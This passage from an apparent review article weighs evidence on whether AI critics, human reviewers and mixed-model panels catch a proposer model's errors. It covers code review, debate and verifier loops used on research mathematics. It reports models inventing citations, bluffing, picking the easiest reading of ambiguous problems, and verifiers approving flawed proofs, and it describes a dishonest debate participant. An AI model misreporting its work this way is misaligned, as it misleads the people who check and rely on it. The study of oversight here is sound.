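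The study's worst flaw for the question of blind spots is that Opus planted the errors deliberately, so the results can't show whether Opus overlooks mistakes it makes unintentionally. Song repeated the comparison on ReaLMistake, a collection of real errors by GPT-4 and Llama 2, and the mixed pair found only 0.5 points more errors than two same-model reviews (−1.2 to 2.2). Those models are old, and the task was only to detect whether a response contained an error, but the result is still a reason not to expect a 14-point gain in practice.

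### Separating ability from difference

To separate the two effects, several models would each write plans and then review all the plans, including their own. This is a *factorial design*, which Song also recommends. The table gives invented miss rates for a strong and a weak model.

| Critic | Misses among the strong model's errors | Misses among the weak model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 30% | 10% |
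| Weak model | 50% | 40% |

When a user of the weak model switches to the strong critic, the miss rate falls from 40% to 10%, and the user may credit the change of developer. The miss rate rises from 30% to 50% when a user of the strong model switches to the weak critic. On average, the models miss 35% of their own errors and 30% of each other's. Each average includes each model once as critic and once as proposer, so differences in ability largely cancel, and the remaining 5-point difference is an estimate of the effect of shared blind spots.

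A direct comparison, like a test of adversarial prompts, should have the critics judge errors the models really made, with equal effort and at equal rates of false rejection. Jin and colleagues ran a test with much of this structure and found a large effect, but they used medical images.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review (2026)* used two leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex). Each wrote programs, then reviewed and revised both its own and the other model's.

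| Author | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | −10 |

The two same-model arrangements had a combined net gain of 15 programs, compared with 11 for the two cross-model arrangements. A different model looks like the better reviewer only in the first two rows. Reviewers from the other model fixed slightly more programs than same-model reviewers did (29 against 24) but broke twice as many (18 against 9). Claude was the better reviewer of both models' work, and GPT-5.5's drafts had more faults to fix.

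The counts are small and don't separate the ability to find a fault from the ability to repair it. Still, for programs written by Claude, the stronger model here, review by GPT-5.5 was significantly worse than no review.

### Critics that have to prove the fault

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to the shop's database move. Coding agents had to move whole software projects to a new language, framework, platform or build system without changing how the software behaves. Of 520 attempts, 88 completed the move and passed every prepared test. Six critics then had an hour each to find a difference that the tests had missed. An objection counted only if the critic supplied a test that the original software passed and the new version failed.

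Two of the critics used Claude Opus 5 and found a fault in 55.7% and 53.4% of the 88 projects. The other four, which included GPT models and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, found faults in between 21.6% and 26.1%. Changing the model made a difference of about 30 points, while the two Opus critics differed by only about 2 points despite having different instructions and settings.

Overall, critics found faults in 33.9% of the projects by models of their own family and 34.3% of the others. The gap was larger for the Opus critics, who found faults in 40.8% of Opus's projects and 65.0% of the rest. The other critics also found faults in fewer of Opus's projects, 17.1% compared with 29.1% of the rest. Both groups' rates were lower for Opus's projects by roughly the same proportion, which suggests that Opus's work simply had fewer or subtler faults.

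This comparison depends somewhat on the scale. In odds, which Jin and colleagues used, the fall is 63% for the Opus critics and 50% for the others, so a modest blind spot remains possible. The task may also hide a blind spot, because the critics had the original software and could discover a wrong assumption by running both versions.

The four weaker critics still found the only known fault in 4 projects, compared with 7 for the two Opus critics. But without the Opus critics, the panel would have accepted 46 projects instead of 28.

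In contrast, *AudioProcessBench (2026)* found that most of its critics, including some of the strongest, were worse at judging their own reasoning about audio recordings than other models' reasoning. This could again be because the stronger models make subtler mistakes, so this result is weaker evidence than a comparison in which other critics judge the same mistakes.

### Pairs of equal ability

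Another approach is to compare models that are about equally accurate. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal (2026)* does this with a simpler signal than a critique. A second model reads the first model's answer, and high uncertainty as it reads suggests that the answer may be wrong. The table compares this signal with the first model's own uncertainty, for models of similar size from different families. AUROC is again the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one.

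| First model | Second model | Second model's lead in accuracy (points) | AUROC, first model's uncertainty | AUROC, second model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Llama-3-8B | 29 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| OLMo-7B | Mistral-7B | 28 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| OLMo-7B | Qwen-7B | 21 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | 8 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-7B | Mistral-7B | 7 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

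The second model gave the better warning only when it was much more accurate than the first. When their accuracy was close, the first model's own uncertainty was more useful, even though the second model came from another family. All three favourable pairs have the same weak first model, and written critiques might give different results. Still, the last three rows suggest that using a model from a different family is not enough.

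Older evidence also shows that ability matters. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) had 17 models judge answers from eight models to questions in mathematics, programming and other kinds of reasoning. Stronger models were better critics, and weaker models' answers were easier to judge. But some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers almost as well as the stronger model itself did, or even better. This hints that using a different model as the critic can sometimes make up for its lower ability. However, the models of the time were poor critics. With worked examples in the prompt, they averaged 50.7, while random guessing scored 50.8.

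*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* shows how much an outside check can add for a weak proposer. Each of eight models wrote 44 mathematics questions with answers and revised them until they passed its own critique. The other seven models then looked for faults. They rejected 35 of GPT-3.5's questions and 29 of those by Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, but none by the four strongest models. Each model had up to five attempts at a valid question, so the strong models' self-critique may still have failed at times. Nearly all of GPT-3.5's outside critics were better at mathematics than it was, so its result doesn't show whether they caught faults it had missed because they were more capable or because they were different models.

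### Debate between different models

Debate among copies of one model usually did no better than a vote. Different models might do better because they don't start with the same errors. *Beyond Symmetric Agents (2026)* reviews earlier work and identifies mixing different models as the most consistently reported reason that debate helps.

*Group Perspective Matters (2026)* separates the effect of mixing models from that of other kinds of variety. It compares identical copies, copies with different assigned personalities, different models with the same prompt, and different models with different personalities. Performance rose steadily in that order. Mixing models can also limit the damage from a bad participant. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers (2026)*, one panel member argued dishonestly, and replacing an honest member from the same model family with an honest model from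 another family improved the result in every setting.

Mixing can also lower the average ability of the team. *The Cost of Consensus (2026)* had ten debaters answer difficult arithmetic problems. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B reached 58.8% accuracy, but a team of five Qwen and five Llama-3.1-8B models reached only 33.7%. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral models also lost accuracy on knowledge questions.

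The results from *M3MAD-Bench* are less extreme. Li and colleagues compared mixed-model teams with single-model teams, and the mixed teams only occasionally beat the best single-model team. In two sets of results, the mixed teams came within a point of the best single-model team, while the worst single-model team was about 9 points behind in one set and 33 in the other. A mixed team could therefore be a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best for the task.

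Each of these comparisons would need a baseline vote among the same mix of models, with the same number of answers, to show that the discussion itself helped.

### False alarms from outside critics

An outside critic can object to a sound plan because the critic lacks knowledge that the proposer has. Song classified 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms (9.4%) as gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge. In 136 of these, the objection was that a real feature or tool didn't exist. In the database example, a critic with older training data might object that the backup program has no such option. The figure is rough because the classification relied on unvalidated keywords and some of the "false alarms" may be real faults that Opus hadn't planted.

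Outside reviewers raised about as many false alarms per review as Opus did, between three and four. But they labelled 55% of theirs major or critical, compared with 28% for Opus. That is about two serious-looking false alarms per review instead of one, and each may take the user some time to investigate.

A critic that can run code may still reject correct work. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 157 faulty programs and 143 correct ones. It caught every fault but also rejected 26 of the correct programs (18.2%). In 168 of its 300 reviews, it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that, so the run gave no evidence about the original. Stronger models did better here too. In two pairs of models from the same developer, the stronger models rejected 3.8% and 9.4% of the correct programs, while the weaker ones rejected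 more than 18%.

False alarms matter most when most of the proposer's plans are correct. Suppose a critic catches every error but rejects 18.2% of correct plans. If half of 1,000 plans are wrong, the critic raises 500 justified objections and 91 false ones. If only 50 are wrong, it raises 50 justified objections and 173 false ones, so more than three quarters of its objections are mistaken. A proposer that defers to the critic would then spoil many correct plans, as happened when GPT-5.5 revised Claude's programs.

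One remedy is to require evidence for each objection. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, critics had to point to a specific error that someone else could check. A panel of other models unanimously upheld 566 of the 618 claims that an answer was wrong and rejected only 10. Hong and colleagues' requirement for a working test is stricter. But such rules also exclude justified doubts. A critic that suspects the shop's backup is incomplete can't prove it from the plan, so it also needs a way to ask about it.

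## Human critics, alone and assisted by a model

A human critic can know things that appear neither in the plan nor in any model's training data. For example, an administrator who left the refunds table out of a backup could immediately spot the problem with a plan that relies on that backup. But people also miss faults that a model would catch, because they are in a hurry, lack the technical knowledge or trust text that reads well. A person adds more to a model's check when the two tend to miss different faults.

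### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues tested in 2022 whether a model's critiques help people check its own work. The task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Paid reviewers listed every flaw they could find in a summary, alone or after seeing eight critiques by the model. With the critiques, they listed about 50% more flaws and found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without help.

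A longer list of complaints may just contain more bad ones, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. Reviewers found the deliberate flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted complaints valid and 73% of the unassisted ones. With assistance, valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

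This is good evidence that the critiques helped, but people had planted those flaws, so the test doesn't show whether the model overlooks the flaws it tends to produce itself.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. Reviewers found nothing wrong with fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries and more than 30% of the strongest model's. This was partly because the larger models' summaries were better. But even among summaries in which a person had found a flaw, models wrote fewer helpful critiques when a larger model had written the summary. Larger models were also better critics, by enough that self-critique still became more helpful as model size increased.

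Saunders and colleagues then asked whether models mention in their critiques every flaw they can detect. They compared two ways of choosing between two answers to the same question. The first chooses the answer that the model scores as less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model critiques each answer, a person judges how serious the valid criticisms are, and the answer with the less serious criticisms is chosen. For summaries, choosing by score gave better answers than choosing by critique, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models.

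This suggests that the models detected problems they didn't explain. However, a score can also reflect features that aren't faults, such as a writing style that usually goes with poor summaries. The result also depends on the task, since critiques did better than scores on addition and reading comprehension. Someone checking a plan therefore has reason to ask for a rating as well as a list of faults. A low rating with no serious fault listed may mean the model has left something out.

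### Bugs found by people, a model and both together

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. They compared it with contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, who had a median of five years' experience with Python. The comparison used two sets of bugs, one that contractors had inserted into ChatGPT's code and one of ChatGPT's own mistakes that a contractor had already noticed.

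CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred the model's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% on natural ones.

The contractors who inserted bugs had to check that a model critic missed each one at least once in three tries, which makes the model's lead on those bugs more impressive. The natural bugs favour people, because a person had already found each one. Neither set includes natural ChatGPT mistakes that people overlook, so the experiment doesn't measure how many of those a model would catch.

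The models also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as thorough as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than critiques by people working alone. The contractors mostly filtered the model's comments, often deleting them or keeping them unchanged and less often adding their own.

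CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it objected to an answer, a second person read both the answer and the objection, and in 24% of these cases found a problem and substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT objected to. If it objected to a quarter of all the answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the total, the same share that people found without critiques. CriticGPT would still save time by showing people which answers to check.

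### Reviews of the same work

More recent studies compare reviews of the same work by people and models. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied changes to files of instructions for coding agents working on a software project. An error in such a file resembles the false belief about the backup, since an agent that reads the file will act on the error. In 139 cases, both people and an AI had reviewed a change that included an AI-written file. In 109 of these (78%), people raised at least one substantive concern that the AI had missed. Yang and colleagues don't report the number of cases in which the AI raised a substantive concern that people had missed.

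People and AI reviewers also concentrated on different things.

| Concern | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The rule shouldn't exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Rules or examples conflict | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, layout or formatting | 2.8% | 19.0% |

The researchers then gave three coding agents the full projects and counted how many of 1,912 validated human concerns they raised. OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, raised 3.9%, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together they raised 6.9%. The concerns that all three missed were not trivial, since the developers who wrote the changes acted on 71% of them, compared with 55% of those that at least one agent raised.

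The agents missed nearly all the concerns they could have checked. None raised any of the 38 human concerns about files, commands or practices that didn't exist, although they had access to the whole project. Of 134 concerns about commands or links that wouldn't work, Claude Code and Codex each raised 9. Yang and colleagues conclude that AI is blind to matters of judgement, such as whether a rule is needed, but these omissions mean that can't be the main explanation. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were shorter than 600 characters. The results may therefore reflect how little these products comment on instruction files by default more than what the models could find if asked.

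Models did better on ordinary code. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns human reviewers' comments into tests, which pass if the automated review leads to a fix for the same problem. Yang and colleagues report that single tools recover 20% to 32% of the human concerns on this benchmark, and four tools together recover 41.5%. But only comments about something checkable can become tests, so this method leaves out many concerns that depend on judgement.

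In one case, Codex and Claude both objected to a file that called Java 21 the latest long-term release, saying the latest was Java 25. Yang and colleagues describe this as two model families inventing the same version, but Java 25 did come out as a long-term release in September 2025, so the models may have judged an older file by newer facts. Either way, a second model would have confirmed the first one's objection, while the human reviewer knew the file was correct.

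### How to read a small overlap

Reviews of the same scientific paper often overlap very little. In one case from *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, four people together found 14 valid flaws in a paper and a model also found 14, with almost none in common. One flaw the people found was that the paper made no comparison with traditional methods, while one the model found was that all four of the paper's validation checks relied on prompting a language model.

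A person and a model can find mostly different flaws in a paper just because each found a small part of a long list. Suppose a paper has 140 possible flaws, and two reviewers each find 14 at random. They will have only 1.4 in common on average, even if neither has any blind spot. To show that people and models have different blind spots, a study has to compare the overlap between a person and a model with the overlap between two people.

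*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports an older comparison in which 39% of GPT-4's comments on papers matched a comment by a given human reviewer, about the same as the overlap between two human reviewers. Yang and colleagues give no such human baseline for their recovery rates, so a second person might also have missed most of the 1,912 concerns.

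Differences in what people and models comment on are better evidence that they look for different things. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), people wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about a paper's novelty or the paper as a whole. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that people criticised unclear writing more often, while several models focused more on reproducibility. People and models also agreed more about strengths than about weaknesses.

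*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) looked at overall ratings. Three models rated accepted papers above rejected ones, but unlike human reviewers, they didn't rate papers chosen for talks above those chosen for posters. This is weaker evidence that people judge better, since conferences use human ratings to make these decisions.

In the biomedical study *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found four errors in how papers presented their results. GPT-5 found one of these and three others that the evaluator had missed. When listing a paper's limitations, models tended to name the same ones, while experts differed from one another. GPT-5 scored the overlap and may have rated similar-sounding answers as more alike than they are. But the result fits Kohli's estimate that a panel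 of people has more effective votes than a panel of models.

Using several models may be a cheaper way to catch the errors one model misses than adding a human critic. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, several models together caught 83.3% of planted errors, while the best single model caught 71.6%.

### What a person's second guess is worth

People who re-check their own judgements also tend to repeat their errors. Psychologists have measured this with numerical guesses, whose errors are easy to calculate. In 2008, Vul and Pashler found that the average of two guesses by the same person is more accurate than the first guess, and that the gain is larger if the person waits before guessing again.

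Averaging two guesses helps most when they fall on opposite sides of the truth. If an event happened in 1800 and someone guesses 1780 and then 1830, the average is 5 years off. If the second guess is 1770 instead, the average is 25 years off, which is worse than the first guess.

In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked 101 students to guess the dates of 40 historical events twice. Before the second guess, they told about half the students to assume the first was wrong and think of reasons why. This is much like telling a model to critique its own answer.

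| Second guess | Reduction in error from averaging | Guesses on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, simply asked again | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same person, told to assume an error | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another person | 7.1% | 17.6% |

Herzog and Hertwig concluded that a second guess made in this way is worth about half as much as another person's. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, showed that this figure depends on how one measures the gain. Herzog and Hertwig had calculated the change in error for each event and taken each student's median. Students who were simply asked again repeated their first guess 20% of the time. If averaging improves 45% of a student's guesses, worsens 35% and leaves 20% unchanged, the median change is zero, even though the student benefits overall.

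White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. It fell by 5.1 years in both groups, so assuming an error had no advantage over guessing again. Herzog and Hertwig accepted in their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), that the advantage depends on the measure. They argued that the instruction is partly meant to get people to change their answers, so a measure shouldn't remove that effect. Their argument is reasonable, but changing an answer is useful only if it reduces the error.

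Thinking about how a first guess went wrong can even do harm. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) reports nine studies with 8,465 participants, some of whom were asked whether their first guess was too high or too low before they guessed again. Those who were asked were more likely to make a second guess that was more extreme in the same direction. Someone who had guessed 64% when the truth was 55%, for example, might now say 70%. For most questions, this reduced the benefit of averaging the two guesses, and sometimes eliminated or reversed it, but it helped when the correct answer was extreme.

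### One person many times, or two people once

*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) reports the largest comparison. Over three years, visitors to a Dutch casino chain made about 1.2 million guesses of how many objects were in a large container, for a prize of €100,000. Averaging five or ten guesses from one person was less accurate than averaging one guess each from two people.

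The explanation splits the error of each guess into three parts. One part is common to everyone. Another is the person's own lasting bias, which varies between people with variance τ². The third is random noise, with variance σ², which changes with every guess. Averaging endless guesses by one person removes the noise but leaves the personal bias, with variance τ². Averaging one guess each from T people leaves a variance of (τ² + σ²)/T. The two are equal when

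T = 1 + σ²/τ².

In the casino data, the variance of personal bias was about twice that of the noise, so T is about 1.5. However many guesses one person makes, together they are worth at most about as much as guesses from one and a half people. This limit is the same 1/φ ceiling that applies to a panel of judges, because two guesses by the same person have a correlation of τ²/(τ² + σ²), or two thirds, and 1 divided by two thirds is 1.5.

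Neither method removes an error that everyone shares. In 2015, the geometric mean of all 407,622 guesses was 86% too high. Several human reviewers can likewise approve the database plan if everyone in the shop wrongly believes the backup is complete.

A delay made people's guesses more useful. The correlation between a person's first two guesses was above 0.8 when the person made both at the same time and about 0.5 when several weeks passed between them. People chose when to guess, so the delay may not be the only cause. Van Dolder and van den Assem also note that a separate replication found no benefit from delay. The nearest equivalent for a model is a fresh context, which leaves the weights unchanged.

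### Real and assigned dissent

A group that wants criticism can appoint a devil's advocate. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Each participant favoured low compensation in a legal case and learned that two others agreed. In some groups, a third person argued for high compensation. Participants either learned that this was the person's true opinion or saw the experimenter ask the person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so any difference in the participants' thinking must have come from the assigned role.

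Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison of this kind, the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. Their own experiment measured the number and quality of people's solutions. A real dissenter worked better than a devil's advocate whose true opinion was unknown, one who disagreed with the position they were assigned to argue, and even one who agreed with it.

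These results concern how people respond to arguments, whereas a model told to attack its own plan may fail to find good ones. But a person who tells a model to do this also knows that it raised objections because it was asked to, and may dismiss a sound objection for that reason.

### Reading the model's critique first

A person who reads the model's critique before the plan may adopt its blind spots. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, reviewers listed about 150 flaws with the model's help for every 100 they listed without it, but roughly 100 of those 150 came from the model. The reviewers' own contributions fell from 100 to about 50. Some of the missing 50 were probably flaws the model had already named, but others may be flaws the reviewers stopped looking for. The reviewers also edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used.

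Two studies found that groups were less accurate when their members could see each other's answers. Da and Huang (2015), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied a website where users forecast company earnings. Users who looked at more of the other forecasts made more accurate forecasts themselves, but they relied less on what only they knew, so the average of all the forecasts became less accurate. Frey and van de Rijt, in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, compared groups who answered separately with groups who could see earlier answers. On 25 questions, the separate groups reached more correct majorities in every session except one, which was a tie. In one session, the separate groups got 24 right and the others got 17.

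Something similar may be happening in scientific reviewing. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that models criticise papers' appendices far more than people used to. Of 800 papers submitted to a machine learning conference from 2021 to 2024, only 159 got a human review that criticised the appendix. After the current models came out, such criticism rose sharply in reviews posted by people. Longer appendices could explain part of the rise, but reviewers who use models to write their reviews are a likely cause. If a conference counts such a review as an independent human opinion, it is partly counting the model's opinion twice.

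People don't always defer to models. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that software projects adopted only 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers, a significantly lower rate than for human suggestions. But this doesn't show whether people notice what a model leaves out.

If one person makes the final decision, they may do best to read the model's critique, since it helped reviewers find more flaws. If the person's approval is meant to be a separate check, they should write down their own objections before they see the model's.

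### Cost and skill

McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code, most of it quite short, but still caught fewer inserted bugs than the models. The researchers think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they lacked specialist knowledge (of a particular Python library, for example) and the bugs were difficult. They also say some people could surely have done better than the models, but such people are harder to find and probably cost more.

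In practice, human review is often much more superficial. Yang and colleagues found that 71.9% of changes to instruction files got no substantive review of the instructions from anyone, and 18.9% of human comments were only approvals. Managing agents also takes up reviewers' attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* reports that about a quarter of human comments on agent-written changes were commands to an agent.

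At 50 minutes each, a person would need 833 hours to review the 1,000 migration plans from the earlier example. Reviewing only the 760 plans that the model critic approved, 40 of which are wrong, would still take 633 hours. A model could instead list the assumptions behind each plan, and the administrator could confirm the few that nobody can check from the text, such as what the backup covers, which would take much less time.

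## What outside checks found after a model had approved its own work

In most working systems, the model proposes something and revises it until it passes the model's own check. Only then does a person or a test check the result. Several groups have published what these outside checks found, mostly in mathematics.

These figures are easy to misread because the outside checks cover only approved work. In the earlier example, 5.3% of the approved migration plans were wrong, but a better proposer could produce the same rate with a critic that approves everything. An administrator who reviewed only the approved plans also couldn't tell how many sound plans the critic had rejected.

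### 700 open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 a Google DeepMind team tried the 700 problems the site then listed as open. The team used Aletheia, a research system with three parts that all run on Gemini. A generator writes a solution, a verifier checks it and a reviser repairs it. These steps repeat until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out.

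Mathematicians then graded the approved solutions. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, give the counts at each stage.

| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Tried | 700 |
| Aletheia returned a solution as potentially correct | 212 |
| Mathematicians could grade the solution | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| New, at least in part | 4 |

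So 68.5% of the graded solutions were fundamentally flawed, although the verifier had passed them. The count in the last row also fell. The January paper counted five new solutions, after moving one to the list of rediscoveries, and the later paper counts four.

The verifier raised the share of right answers by at most 4.6 percentage points. This estimate leaves out the 12 solutions that were too ambiguous to grade and assumes the verifier never rejected a right answer. In that case, Aletheia found a right answer to 13 of 688 problems (1.9%), and filtering raised the share of right answers to 6.5%. If the verifier did reject some right answers, the gain was smaller. By the same reasoning, Aletheia ended up approving a wrong answer on at least 28% of the problems where it had no right one. These estimates treat the whole loop as one verdict per problem, although the verifier may have rejected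 many earlier drafts.

The 50 solutions that were technically correct but answered the wrong question are the clearest sign of a shared error. Feng and colleagues say that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even if an expert would see that nobody meant it. A verifier that runs on the same model will probably read the question the same way, and the proof is sound under that reading. The false belief about the backup is a similar case.

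### What the separate check adds

Feng and colleagues still consider the separate verifier worthwhile, because the model could recognise flaws it had missed while writing once it saw the final solution without the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that training may reward the model for guessing or bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look well supported. The second explanation is similar to the reason a fresh context helps.

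The researchers compared Aletheia with Deep Think, a Gemini system without Aletheia's propose-and-critique loop. On 30 olympiad-style problems, Aletheia scored 93% and beat Deep Think on the same base model at every amount of computation they tried. Deep Think solved only 8 of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had got right, using about twice the computation. This second comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only problems Aletheia had got right. Deep Think may have solved others on which Aletheia failed.

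Aletheia can also return no solution. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were right. This is useful to mathematicians who have little time to check solutions. But the problems left unanswered are probably harder, so part of the high accuracy probably comes from leaving them out. To isolate the verifier's contribution, we would need to know how often the generator's first drafts were right on the problems Aletheia answered.

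The verifier was weak on citations. Without web access, the model invented papers. With search and training in how to use it, the model mostly cited real papers but sometimes credited them with results they don't contain. For example, it relied on a "classical result" about prime factors that it attributed to a 1976 paper by Galambos, but the paper has no such result.

### First Proof

In the First Proof project, mathematicians give AI systems research problems they have solved but not yet published. The first ten appeared in February 2026. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on all ten twice, with a different version of Gemini each time. Gemini 3 Deep Think then reviewed the output, with instructions to check it line by line and declare it correct, fixable or wrong.

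Both runs ended with solutions to the same six problems. The final review and the experts agreed that seven of these twelve solutions were correct. The table lists the other five and one more that the review removed.

| Solution | Final review | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, problem 5 | Fixable, then revised | Correct |
| Run A, problem 7 | Fixable, then revised | Critically flawed |
| Run A, problem 8 | Correct | Inadequate |
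| Run B, problem 3 | Wrong, so removed | No assessment reported |
| Run B, problem 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| Run B, problem 8 | Correct | Correct, according to 5 of 7 |

The proof for problem 7 contained a known mistake. It assumed that a shape with a certain kind of twofold symmetry must have an even Euler characteristic. According to the official comments on the problem, this holds only if the shape satisfies some finiteness conditions. The review found something to fix in this solution, but the mistake remained. In problem 5, run B used an outdated definition of one of the terms.

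The headline result of six problems solved out of six attempted counts the better of two solutions to each problem, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they used their own expertise to choose. Of the twelve approved solutions, nine were right (75%). For problems 5, 7 and 8, a user without an expert would have had two approved solutions and no way to tell which was right.

This is far better than the 6.5% on the Erdős problems. Both the model and the system around it had improved, but every First Proof problem also had a known solution of moderate length, whereas nobody knew whether most of the Erdős problems were within reach. If the proposer is right more often, a larger share of the approved work will be right even if the verifier is no better.

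OpenAI also attempted the first ten problems. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* describes a model in training that was meant to think for hours and "remain highly confident in its conclusions". The company called six of its solutions highly likely to be correct, but people soon found a flaw in one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the number that held up at about five. People gave the model some guidance, so the count doesn't measure what the model's own checking achieved.

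### Blind refereeing of 39 solutions

The second batch, in June 2026, was a stricter test. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems and sent the 39 resulting solutions to expert referees, who didn't know which system had written each one. Each system was supposed to submit a solution to every problem, so none could improve its record by answering only the easier ones. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution needed no more than minor revisions.

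One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. Two others, one from UCLA and one from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, were programs that mainly called the same model many times. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that such programs can improve on the model alone, but at a high price. The whole batch cost $117 with single prompts, $3,186 with the Zurich system, and $4,799 with UCLA's.

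Some serious errors remained after this extra work. UCLA's solution to problem 3 relied on a lemma that the referees disproved with a counterexample. The solution presented this lemma and another key step as consequences of published work, but neither seems to appear in the sources it cites. Princeton's system, which used Gemini, tried to prove that the answer to problem 1 was no when it is yes, and spent most of its proof verifying a condition it didn't need. A technical fault disrupted that system's run, so its failures may be weak evidence about its method.

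The referees noticed that AI solutions often worked through routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest one, sometimes with a remark that it follows from "standard arguments". A critic that shares the proposer's judgement of what is obvious will find plenty of careful steps to confirm, and may accept the hardest one without a full argument because it seems standard to the critic too.

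The systems' attempts to check citations also failed often. Referees flagged missing or wrong references in 8 of the 10 solutions from the single prompts, 6 of the 9 from Zurich and 5 of the 10 from UCLA, so the extra checking may have helped. Several solutions to problem 2 closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, down to its labels for points, without proper credit, and two didn't mention it at all.

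### A refinement loop with a unanimous panel

Nvidia's entry in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad shows in more detail how a model's own scores compare with outside marks. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a general version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions they had trained further on mathematical proofs.

1. The three versions write 384 proofs of a problem, using eight different prompts.
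2. The two specialised versions judge each proof eight times each, giving it 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. If all sixteen judgments of some proof are 1, the panel accepts it and the search ends after that round.
4. Otherwise, the models revise up to sixteen of the best proofs in light of the critiques, and the panel judges the new versions. This repeats for up to eight rounds in all.

The system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. The official graders gave full marks on four problems and one point out of seven each on problems 3 and 6. The panel's own scores, converted to the same scale, totaled about 32, and the whole difference came from problems 3 and 6.

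These figures suggest that a strict panel from the proposer's own model family separated complete proofs from incomplete ones without a mistake on six problems. The four proofs with full marks apparently all had the panel's unanimous approval. The panel must have given the two weak proofs about 4 of 14 points between them, compared with the graders' 2. A unanimously approved proof would have been worth 7 points by itself, so the panel can't have accepted either.

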